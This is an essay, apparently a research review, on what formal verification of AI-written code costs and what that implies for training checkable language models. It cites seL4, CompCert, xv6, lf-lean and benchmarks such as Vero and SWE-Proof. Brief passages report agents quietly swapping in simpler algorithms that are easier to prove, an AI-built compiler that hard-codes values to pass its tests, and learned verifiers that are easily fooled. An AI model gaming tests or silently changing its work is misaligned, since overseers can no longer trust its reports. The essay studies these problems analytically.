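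Whether the price of a proof or its ratio to the price of the code matters more depends on who is paying. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann argues that most software goes unverified because its bugs are likely to cost less than a proof would. If so, a large enough fall in the price of proofs would make verification worthwhile, regardless of the price of code. An overseer who wants proofs for everything a powerful model writes must consider the ratio, because the total cost of the proofs grows with the model's output. With a burden of 10, the overseer needs ten times as much computing for proofs as the model uses to write the code.

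AI agents make the ratio easier to measure, since a researcher can hold the model constant and count the tokens (the word-pieces it reads and writes) used for code and for proof. Few projects have published both counts. Practitioners guess, mostly from toy problems, that the burden varies by a factor of 3 to 10 within one application area and by a factor of 10 to 100 between areas.

### A textbook in 15 hours

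The largest reported saving in human work comes from Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* project, published in February 2026. It used AI models to translate the statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from the proof language Rocq into Lean. The models also had to prove that each translation meant the same as the original.

For each Rocq statement, a tool derives a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. The model then translates the statement into Lean, another tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq, and the model proves that the original and converted versions are equivalent. Nobody has to write a specification for each statement, because the same definition of equivalence applies to all of them.

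The models translated and verified 1,237 of the 1,276 statements (97%) without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and were blocking the other 33. After a person solved those six in about 15 hours, the models finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that doing the whole job by hand would have taken 3 person-months of translation and 2.5 person-years of proof, and puts the saving at more than 350-fold.

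The estimate is rough. Theorem Labs used a median rate from past verification projects, 2,558 lines of verified program per person-year. That gives 2.3 person-years for the original statements, which are about 6,000 lines, but would give nearly 10 for the Lean translation, which is about 25,000. The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements, not the time spent building the tools.

The proof burden fell much less than the human work did. Theorem Labs' estimates imply a burden of 10 for people (2.5 years to 3 months). For the models, the only available measure is length. The finished translation has 215,000 lines of proof for 25,000 lines of Lean, or 8.6 to 1. Over the whole project, the models produced about 7 million lines of proof and 1.5 million lines of Lean, or 4.7 to 1. If a line of either takes a model about the same effort, the burden fell from 10 to between about 5 and 9.

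The project also depended on dividing up the work. More than 90% of the statements rely on earlier ones. When a model tried to translate a statement together with more than nine of the statements it relied on, it always failed. The researchers instead gave it the earlier translations as finished, trusted parts, so it only had to translate what was new.

### A kernel in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, using Claude Code agents to write the proofs. The project took 102 days, including building the framework the proofs rely on. Even if both researchers worked every day, the total is 204 person-days, a little under one working year. That is less than a twentieth of the effort behind the correctness proof of the seL4 kernel, which is only about a third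 longer than xv6.

Their proof also covers things that seL4's developers left out or postponed. xv6 runs on several processor cores and accepts interrupts while the kernel is running, and its file system has to recover after a power failure. The proof applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. But it doesn't show that one program can't read another's data, which the seL4 group did prove.

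Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, a teaching kernel. They fixed the bugs, made a few other minor changes, and verified the rest of the kernel as it was, although nobody had designed it with proof in mind. They therefore gave up almost no speed or functionality, whereas seL4's designers accepted slower responses to hardware partly to keep the proof manageable. A teaching kernel probably has fewer hard-to-prove optimizations than a commercial one, so verifying a commercial kernel may require larger sacrifices.

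The researchers laid out the overall plan for the agents in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. The job took these two experts in verified systems 102 days, and a team without that experience might have needed far longer or failed.

### What a proof costs in dollars

In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) deleted the proofs for 849 functions from eight verified Rust systems and asked models to write new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 94%, at an average of $13.65 and 15 minutes per function.

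The set includes 157 functions from Atmosphere, a microkernel whose developers reported that verification took 1.5 person-years. A model's attempts at all 157 would cost about $2,100 at the average price. The developers' work cost about $450,000, assuming $300,000 per person-year. But that work also included writing the specifications, fixing the code, and finding the lemmas, the intermediate results that break a long proof into manageable steps. The models were given all of these and had to write only the proofs.

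Yang and colleagues tested how much the lemmas helped by removing them from the 460 tasks that used them. Opus 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and the average cost was $52. The $13.65 average covers all 849 tasks, so the cost may be higher partly because these 460 are harder. On the hardest project, which manages groups of computers, the model proved only 41% of the functions without lemmas, at $96 per function. One failed attempt cost more than $500.

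That project is hard because its proofs, like seL4's, depend on invariants. The property a developer wants to prove often isn't strong enough to guarantee that it will still hold after the next operation, so people prove a stronger one. Yang and colleagues found that even Opus 4.5 struggled to do this.

A model might also do well on such tests by reproducing proofs from its training data, so Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* calls for private test sets. The results on Atmosphere are somewhat reassuring, because Opus 4.5 proved 93% of its functions even though the code was not yet public when Yang and colleagues began testing.

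*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) sets agents a larger task, completing 43 small software projects in Lean. Each project has several modules, a fixed specification and blanks for the code and proofs. In one version the agent writes both, and in the other it receives working code and writes only the proofs. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, completed 27 projects when it wrote both and 25 when it wrote only the proofs.

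Running that agent on all 43 projects cost $2,865 when it had to write both code and proofs, and $2,964 when it had to write only proofs. The other three agents also cost less when they had to write both. Writing the code evidently adds too little to the cost to make a visible difference. GPT-5.5 typically settled on its 65 lines of code within the first half-hour and spent the rest of the 90 minutes on proofs, which reached 1,077 lines.

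Writing both the code and the proof can be easier partly because the agent can choose code that suits the proof. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler and less efficient one. They met all 250 requirements with their own algorithms but only 201 with the original ones. Verified software written by people loses speed in the same way. With AI, the choice may be harder to notice, because an agent can make it without telling anyone.

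In ten of the 43 projects, no agent proved every requirement. In one of these, a smart contract that works like a piggy bank, all the agents proved the same 17 requirements and failed to prove the same six. The 17 cover what happens in a single call to the contract, while the six cover every state the contract can reach after any series of calls, so proving them requires an invariant.

### The ratio has hardly moved

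Comparing lines of proof with lines of code gives a rough idea of the burden across these projects:

| Project | Who wrote the proofs | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | people | 8,700 | 165,000 | 19 |
| *Logical Foundations* in Lean | mostly AI | 25,000 | 215,000 | 8.6 |
| Vero projects (GPT-5.5, medians) | AI | 65 | 1,077 | 17 |
| xv6 | AI, with expert guidance | 6,657 | 1,600,000 | 240 |

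The figure for xv6 is high largely because the proof follows the hardware through the steps inside each machine instruction. AI also writes longer proofs than people do. On the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved in Yang and colleagues' tests, its proofs had a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human proofs. The model often failed to predict what the checker could work out, so it spelled out steps that the checker would have filled in.

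Extra lines of proof matter less than they used to. Studies of seL4 found that human effort rose roughly in proportion to lines of proof. An agent can write thousands of lines in an afternoon, and nobody has to read them because the checker verifies them. The figure of 240 for xv6 is therefore not a measure of the burden of proving it, although it does mean more tokens and a longer check.

Comparing the pace of writing code with the pace of verifying it suggests that the burden may even have grown. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Anthropic used parallel agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler for under $20,000 in two weeks, or around 7,100 lines a day. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6 at around 65 lines a day, about 110 times slower. For seL4, the proof took nine times as much work as building the system.

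The figure of 110 is only a rough indication. The kernel's 102 days include the time spent inventing a framework, and the agents that wrote the compiler ran in parallel. The compiler was also weaker in that, according to de Moura, it hard-codes values to pass its tests. Still, he wrote in early 2026 that AI could produce such a compiler but could not yet prove it correct, which suggests that AI made code easier to produce before it did the same for proofs.

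Milnes (2026), in *APAS-VERUS*, took the more direct approach of pricing code and proof separately. He used AI to write and then verify all 121 variants of the algorithms in a textbook, 81 of them parallel. He derives a cost per line for the code and another for the proof, the two figures needed to calculate a verification burden. The proof figure includes the cost of learning the verification tool, so a second project should cost less.

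### When a model has to prove its code

Besides requiring more effort, having to supply a proof might reduce the number of problems a model solves, and that drop is a direct measure of lost capability. Two benchmarks from 2026 allow the comparison, and their results differ widely.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,006 programming-contest problems. In one test, models wrote only code, and in another they also wrote the specification and a proof. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real issues from software projects. An agent had to fix each issue, write a formal version of its fix and prove that version correct. AI judges then confirmed that the two versions matched. The *SWE-Proof* figures with a specification are averages over three verification tools.

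| Test | Code alone | Code with proof | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriContest, GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 6.8% | 91 points |
| SWE-Proof, Claude Opus 4.8, writing its own specification | 85.0% | 84.7% | 0.3 points |
| SWE-Proof, Claude Opus 4.8, with a correct specification supplied | 95.1% | 94.2% | 0.9 points |

Most of the 91 points come from how VeriContest ran its main test, which gave models one attempt and did not let them run the checker. Even when Xie and colleagues supplied a correct specification and correct code, GPT-5.5 proved only 13.8% of the problems. On a sample of 200, it reached 48.5% after ten rounds of reading the checker's error messages and trying again. People also rarely get a long proof right on the first attempt. An earlier model wrote most of the benchmark's own proofs, working as an agent with examples, repeated checks and occasional help from an expert.

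SWE-Proof's agent could run the checker without limit, and its proofs were smaller. The average fix changes two functions and 14 lines, and the proofs rely on assumptions about the rest of the program. The supplied specifications also helped the agent, because Ma and colleagues' system wrote them with access to the correct fix, which nobody would have for a new problem. When the agent wrote its own specifications, it often left out part of the required behavior, so the 0.3-point gap understates the loss from requiring a complete proof.

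The formal language itself can cause a model to make coding errors. In VeriContest, adding a correct formal specification to the ordinary description lowered GPT-5.5's score for writing code from 97.5% to 84.5%. Models often copied number types that exist only for proofs into the program, which then failed to compile. In SWE-Proof, however, a correct specification raised the score by ten points. The issues there are often vague, so the specification supplied missing information, and the agent could test its code and fix such errors.

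AI still does much worse on harder problems. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Dafny, that added the missing proof steps to 92.7% of the programs in an established benchmark. It produced verified programs for only 28.0% of the hard problems in a set from programming contests, where it also had to write the solutions. Not all of that shortfall is due to proof, because a model may fail to solve a hard problem in the first place.

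These results suggest that requiring a proof lowers a strong agent's performance only a little on small repairs with a good specification, but a lot on difficult algorithms. The models were not trained to be checkable for these tests, so the gaps measure the effect of asking an existing model for a proof, whereas Kirchner and colleagues measured what a model lost through training.

### Solving first and translating second

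A model can look for a proof in ordinary mathematical language and translate it into Lean afterwards. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that the company's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18. The proof was in Lean the next day.

This resembles Kim and Lee's arrangement, in which one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution. The solver can use any method, including ones that are awkward to formalize. Translating its proofs takes extra effort but doesn't reduce what it can solve. Some correct proofs may be too laborious to translate, which would leave no way to check them by machine.

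How much translation adds to the total work depends on how hard the proof was to find. A day adds little to the work on a problem that had been open for 35 years, although many agents may have worked in parallel during that day. When the theorem is already known, all the work is translation. De Moura reports that one mathematician with an AI agent formalized the prime number theorem, a classical result on how common primes are, in three weeks and 25,000 lines of Lean. The previous effort took more than a year and dozens of contributors.

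*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives one of the few cost comparisons. Its system rewrites a written proof as semi-formal blocks, confirms that the blocks match the original, and then has a model check each block. Checking 200 proofs eight times each cost $264.24, compared with $30.07 for asking the same model to grade them directly. That is nearly nine times as much, or about 17 cents per check instead of 2. The extra cost of about 15 cents is negligible for a proof that someone intends to rely on, but it would add up to $146 million for someone checking a billion answers.

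These semi-formal checks still rely on a model's judgment, so full translation into Lean could cost much more. The ratio may also vary widely between subjects, because a translator has to write any background theory that Lean's library lacks.

### Does verification stop being a cost?

De Moura's claim that verification is no longer a burden holds only if AI can produce verified software as easily as unverified software. So far, the results meet that condition only in some cases. For a small repair with a correct specification, Opus 4.8 came within a point of meeting it. In Vero, nearly all of the agent's work went into proofs, and 16 of the 43 projects remained unfinished.

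A stronger version of his argument doesn't require proofs to be as cheap as code. He points out that testing and certification have long been the bottleneck, rather than programming, and can take months for software and a year for hardware. Suppose a program costs $1,000 to write, its proof costs $10,000, and the proof replaces $50,000 of testing. The verification burden is 10, yet verifying saves $40,000. If AI then makes the code and the proof ten times cheaper and testing costs the same, the saving rises to $49,000, although the burden is still 10.

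Whether this works in practice depends on how much testing a proof replaces. De Moura's examples of certification shrinking from years to weeks are forecasts. AI may also make testing cheaper, which would reduce the saving. Regulators would have to accept the proofs, and anything the specification omits, such as speed, would still need some testing.

De Moura's best evidence is Morrison's zlib experiment. The agent, an ordinary Claude model with no special training in proof, wrote a Lean version of zlib that passed the library's existing tests, and then proved properties of it. Few people would have paid to verify real software of this kind by hand. But de Moura gives no hours or dollars for the code or the proof, so the experiment shows only that such a proof is feasible, not that it costs as little as the code. He also notes that zlib is easier to verify than a database or a distributed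 system because it runs one step at a time and has a clear published specification.

Proofs could also save money during development. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent $50 to build a fast data store. The result was fast but lost some updates, because the written requirements allowed this. They argue that a formal specification would have prevented the agent from spending the budget on the wrong goal. If so, comparing the cost of proof with the price of the first unverified attempt makes proof look too expensive, since that attempt may be worthless. Their proposed system would try to prove only programs that had beaten the previous best on speed, which would avoid paying for proofs of slower ones. They have not yet measured the saving.

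The cost of keeping proofs up to date is harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues doubt that many developers would pay tens or hundreds of dollars to verify a function every time someone edits it. At $52 per verification, a function that changes once a year adds a trivial amount to an engineer's salary, but one that an agent rewrites twenty times a day costs more than $1,000 a day to verify, even though the code itself may have cost a few cents.

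Kleppmann's prediction holds up better because it concerns the absolute cost of proofs, not their cost relative to code. Someone unwilling to pay for 20 person-years might well pay for 102 days. He expected proofs to need an expert for now and to be fully automated within a few years. The xv6 project fits the first part of that prediction, since its agents still needed two experts to plan the proof.

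Human attention may now be the scarcer resource. Milnes reports that reviewing the code and proofs is now his bottleneck. Kaashoek and Zeldovich skip reading the proofs, because the checker has already accepted them, but someone still has to read each theorem and decide whether it is the right one. As agents produce proofs faster, the number of theorems to read grows in proportion.

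## What does the extra cost buy, and what stays unchecked?

A proof of correctness rules out mismatches between a program and its specification, and people make far more of these than they notice. Before the seL4 group began in earnest to prove the kernel's C code correct, students using the kernel and programmers adapting it to Intel processors had found 16 defects in the code. The group found another 144 while working on the proof. Any remaining mistakes are in parts the proof doesn't cover, such as the specification itself or the unverified code around the program.

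### What the proof caught in seL4

Klein and colleagues report that most of the 144 defects arose because programmers had mistyped something, misread the executable specification, or changed one part of the code and forgotten another. None was a flaw in an algorithm. On Arm processors, for example, the hardware returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the kernel tested for that value, but one place tested for zero. Mistakes like this could often crash the kernel or create a security hole.

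The group had already removed the deeper errors during the first proof, which linked the two specifications. That proof led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them to fix bugs in the design or its algorithms. Some operations failed to check input from user programs, and others broke an invariant partway through. Typos made up a surprisingly large share here too, although the group had tested the executable specification fairly well.

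The 16 defects were found through ordinary use, so these counts don't show that proof finds nine times as many defects as testing. A team that spent 3 person-years testing the C code, as much as the group spent on that proof, would surely have found many of the 144, but it would not have known whether any remained.

According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the 2009 proof. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the startup code. A functional-correctness defect is a departure from the specification, which a sound proof rules out. The lack of such defects is therefore mainly evidence that the proof's assumptions about C and the hardware have held up well in practice. A mistake in the specification wouldn't count as this kind of defect, so the developers still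 test verified code to check that the kernel does what they intended.

### Six years of computing against a verified compiler

Outsiders tested the verified compiler CompCert much harder. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault.

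Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, they found 11 wrong-code bugs that appeared even with optimization disabled. Avionics teams that disable optimization therefore give up speed without ruling out compiler errors.

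At first, the researchers also found bugs in CompCert. Six were wrong-code bugs in its front end, which reads the C program and had no proof at the time. One made the compiled code evaluate −1 ≤ x as false, even though x could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected the oversized numbers, so no wrong program resulted.

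CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. The researchers spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong-code errors.

Csmith did not generate programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the result covers only part of C. CompCert also optimizes less than GCC, which leaves fewer places for mistakes. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since GCC and LLVM produced wrong code even when they weren't optimizing.

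### What a proof has to trust

CompCert's early bugs were all in its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean anything. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides the trusted base into the specification, the tools that check and compile the program, and whatever the program runs on, such as libraries, the operating system and the hardware. In 2014, seL4's trusted base included hand-written assembly code, start-up code, processor cache management and the hardware.

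To see which of these parts fail in practice, Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across groups of computers. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
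| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to ignore repeated requests |

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the intricate rules that keep the computers in agreement, despite searching specifically for them for more than eight months, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools were typically a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and its connecting code had no bugs.

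One of the 11 bugs in the table crashed code that Verdi's developers had verified. When a computer fell behind, a function listed the entries that computer had missed, calling itself once for each entry. If more than 500,000 were missing, these calls used up the memory set aside for them and the server crashed. The proof covered what the function would return but not how much memory it would need.

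The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on specifications and source code, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted base. Still, developers can use the pattern to decide where to test. The researchers built a toolkit that tests only the trusted base, mainly where it meets the verified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

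### When the specification leaves something out

Computers on a network often resend a request if they get no reply. If the request is to move $100 between two accounts, carrying it out twice moves $200. IronFleet's code recognized repeated requests and carried out each one only once, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, the program still passed verification.

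IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that they did not understand the property they set out to prove as including ignoring repeats. They added a comment to the code clarifying this. Two groups of experts had read the same technical term differently, and a programmer relying on the broader reading could have built a faulty application on a verified system.

The other specification error was in a Chapar example about photo sharing. If a user could see a post announcing a photo, the program was supposed to check that the photo was visible too. Instead, it checked that the post was there, which was already established.

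Developers can look for such gaps by breaking a program on purpose and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, either the broken part was unnecessary or the specification is missing a requirement. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automates this. It works only for requirements that somebody remembered to program, because otherwise there is no code to break.

Attempting a stronger proof can also reveal unwanted behavior that a specification allows. When the seL4 group tried to prove that programs can't read each other's data without permission, they found many ways for information to leak, some of which surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The specification allowed most of these leaks, so they weren't coding errors. The group changed how the kernel schedules programs and dealt with the other leaks by adding conditions to the theorem that specify how users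 must set up the system.

### Who checks the question?

For some safety properties, nobody knows how to write a specification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, makes this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. A proof that a program meets its specification closes only the second gap.

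Hatfield-Dodds's example is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to require machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what all of human DNA does, so they can't define "safe" in terms a proof checker could use. Some researchers suggest proving safety relative to a mathematical model of the world, but someone must then show that the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they worked directly on identifying which threats are real. He still wants formal verification to be used as one method among several.

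Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is more optimistic. He doesn't mention Hatfield-Dodds, but he offers a partial response by proposing that a person check the question while the machine checks the answer. For example, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hundreds of pages long, but the theorem itself takes one line to state: *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Anyone who confirms that the Lean version of that statement means the same thing can leave the proof to Lean. Miranda acknowledges that this translation is hard to get right, and he considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

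Miranda's division of labour works well when the statement is much shorter than the proof and its terms have settled meanings, as in most of mathematics and in encryption. It is less reliable for large software systems, whose specifications can be long and contain subtle omissions. Fonseca and colleagues, who were looking for specification errors, did not notice at first that IronFleet's specification allowed repeated requests.

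Hatfield-Dodds's objection holds when a property depends on unknown facts about the world. A biologist could not check a formula for "safe for humans" without knowing which DNA sequences are safe, and that knowledge is missing. This problem would remain even if, as Miranda suspects, mathematics could express almost anything people care about, including love.

Engineers could still verify part of such a system. They might prove that a DNA machine compares every order with a list of known dangerous sequences and refuses any match. That would rule out bugs in the comparison, but the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list.

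### Checked but not understood

As with the Riemann hypothesis, people may not understand why a result is true even when its statement is right and its proof is valid. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-written proofs, checked in Lean, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the version of the satisfiability problem in which each clause has three terms. It held that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than trying all 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of *n* variables, so that the time always grows at least as fast as 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some fixed *c* above zero. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows in proportion to

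*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*),

which eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*.

Anthropic divided the checking much as Miranda recommends. According to the company's notes, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper, and the statement is short so that a reader can check this. Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement in this way in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly slower running time than the paper gives.

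Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination for any problem with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, a number more than 39,000 digits long. The paper doesn't mention this. No computer could store a problem big enough for the algorithm to save any time. The theorem is still true, and a reader could confirm both its statement and the Lean check without learning about this limit.

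Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. The Lean proof had already established that the hypothesis was false, so their main contribution was to make the reason easier to follow. In his Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the result. O'Donnell and Kintali both aimed for simplicity over the fastest possible algorithm, so their more readable proofs gave weaker bounds. A month after the announcements, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) was still reporting progress towards a simpler argument.

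Understanding a proof also helps people see how far its method extends. Fortnow explains that the new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

People, too, can check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a handwritten proof as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

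## What do the software figures imply for training models to be checkable?

The software figures give some reason to expect that making models checkable will reduce their accuracy less as methods improve. One early attempt to verify an operating-system kernel made it ten times slower, while the later seL4 kernel lost about 10% of its speed at passing messages. The figures give less reason to expect that models will become able to justify each answer without any loss. They also don't settle how large either loss will be, because language models differ from software in ways that could make the losses smaller or larger.

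### Which costs correspond

A program corresponds to a model's solution, its proof to the justification the model offers, and the proof checker to the learned verifier. The costs then line up as follows:

| Cost in software | seL4 figure | Cost in a language model | Figure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building reusable proof tools | 9 person-years | Training the model to write checkable answers | not reported |
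| Proving one program correct | 11 person-years, 5 times the work of building it | Justifying one answer | about 100% more computing, if an equally large translator rewrites it at the same length |
| Lost speed and features | messages about 10% slower, interrupt limit about 8 times as long | Lost accuracy | 20 to 35 percentage points |

seL4's well-known ratio of five to one measures the work of proving, so it is the wrong guide to the size of the legibility tax. The better comparison is with how much slower or more limited a verified program is.

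Some verified kernels did very badly by that measure. Klein and colleagues recount that a team at UCLA, which began verifying a version of Unix in the 1970s, had to simplify its kernel so much that it ran about ten times slower. Verisoft, a project from the same period as seL4, accepted a roughly hundredfold slowdown for a highly simplified kernel. These kernels had different aims, so they don't form a trend, but they show that one project can lose far more than another. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment was the first of its kind for language models, so the loss it found may not be typical.

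### Lost accuracy as extra computing

In Leike's unit, the tax is the extra computing a model needs to recover its lost accuracy. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Kirchner and colleagues' checkable model succeeds on 60% of single attempts. With two attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, above the 80% it has to recover, so the tax is 100%. The earlier figure of 76% allowed fractions of an attempt. Kim and Lee's model succeeds on 22.3% of single attempts. Three attempts raise the chance to only 53%, short of the 57% it has to recover. Four raise it to 64%, so the tax is 300%.

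Both taxes are too low because the formula assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts whenever some problems are harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from competition mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small public model, was right on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

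Bay and Yearick describe this spread in difficulty with a number, *ρ*. It is 0 if all problems are equally hard, and 1 if the model always solves some and never solves the rest. For the same Llama model on school mathematics, *ρ* was 0.47. Suppose the success rates on different problems follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for proportions, with average *s*. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then

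*b*/(*a* + *b*) × (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*b* + *n* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *n* − 1),

where *a* + *b* = 1/*ρ* − 1 and *a* = *s* × (*a* + *b*). With *s* = 0.6 and *ρ* = 0.47, *a* is about 0.68 and *b* about 0.45. Four attempts all fail 18% of the time, so four are enough to pass 80%, and three fall just short.

| Accuracy to recover | Attempts if problems are equally hard | Tax | Attempts if *ρ* = 0.47 | Tax |
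|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 2 | 100% | 4 | 300% |
| 22.3% to 57% | 4 | 300% | 16 | 1,500% |

The estimates of the higher taxes are rough because they borrow the spread from a different model. The margin of error on *ρ*, from 0.40 to 0.54, would give between three and five attempts in the top row. The spread in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment was probably wider still. With *ρ* = 0.47 and an average of 60%, all 128 solutions would be right or all would be wrong for about one problem in ten, but they found this for around a third of their problems.

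### Finding the right answer among the attempts

The calculation also assumes a verifier that can always pick out a right answer if there is one. Without a verifier, a user might take the most common answer. Iyengar reports that the accuracy of this method stays near 43% for the Llama model on competition mathematics, even when at least one attempt is right for 98% of the problems.

A verifier that makes mistakes also sets a limit. Suppose it accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and the user picks at random from the answers it accepts. However many attempts the model makes, its accuracy on a problem can't rise above

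*p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers. If the verifier also accepts 20% of wrong answers, accuracy is limited to 87%, and the model needs three attempts instead of two to pass 80%. If it accepts 40% of wrong answers, accuracy is limited to 77%, so the model can never reach 80% and the tax has no upper bound.

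A less accurate model needs a better verifier, because more of its attempts are wrong. To raise accuracy from 60% to 80%, the verifier must accept wrong answers less than 38% as often as right ones. To raise it from 22.3% to 57%, it must accept them less than 22% as often. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, where models resample programs until one passes a set of imperfect tests. They find that no number of attempts lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. Once they counted the harm from wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, so 16 attempts may be too many.

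Checkability training should make it easier to pick a correct solution from several attempts, since it produces a verifier suited to the model's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues gave their verifiers batches in which half the solutions were correct, and the highest-scoring solution was correct more often in later training rounds. A checkable model may therefore benefit more from extra attempts than an ordinary model.

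seL4's proof took 500% or 900% extra work, depending on whether the tools count. Taxes of 300% and 1,500% look similar in size, but a model has to make the extra attempts for every question, while seL4's developers did their extra work once. seL4's recurring penalties are a 10% slowdown in messages and an interrupt limit eight times the achievable figure, which is a 700% increase. A tax of 300% falls between those two, and 1,500% is well above both.

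### An exact checker or a learned one

A proof checker applies fixed rules. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory of interactive proofs likewise treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. A learned verifier isn't guaranteed to do that. Prover-verifier training also requires generating convincing wrong answers for the verifier to learn from, a step that a proof checker doesn't need.

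Adding more learned verifiers may not help much, because AI judges tend to share their mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one set of competition problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Lean's developers, by contrast, can run several independent checkers on one proof, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. A majority vote among AI judges helps only if it raises the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. If the vote raises the first rate from 80% to 88% but the second from 30% to 36%, the accepted answers become less reliable. Real judges had this problem on the competition mathematics but not on a graduate-level science test.

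Software proofs take so much work partly because they must be exact. A proof checker needs every step in a format it can process, and a restrictive format can exclude sound methods, as the SAT Competition's rules once did. A learned verifier can accept a solution that skips an obvious step or uses an unfamiliar method. A model could justify many answers in a few lines, whereas seL4's proof is many times longer than its code, so the software ratios may overstate the work of justifying an ordinary answer. But a verifier that fills in missing steps is also easier to fool, so some of this saving comes from making the check less sound.

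### Questions without a specification

seL4's developers could prove the code against a specification, but most questions that people ask a language model have none. Someone who asks whether a contract is fair hasn't defined "fair", so the verifier has to work out what would count as a right answer as well as whether the model has given one. Kirchner and colleagues add that some judgments are hard to justify in words at all. People recognize faces easily, for instance, but struggle to explain how they know whose face it is.

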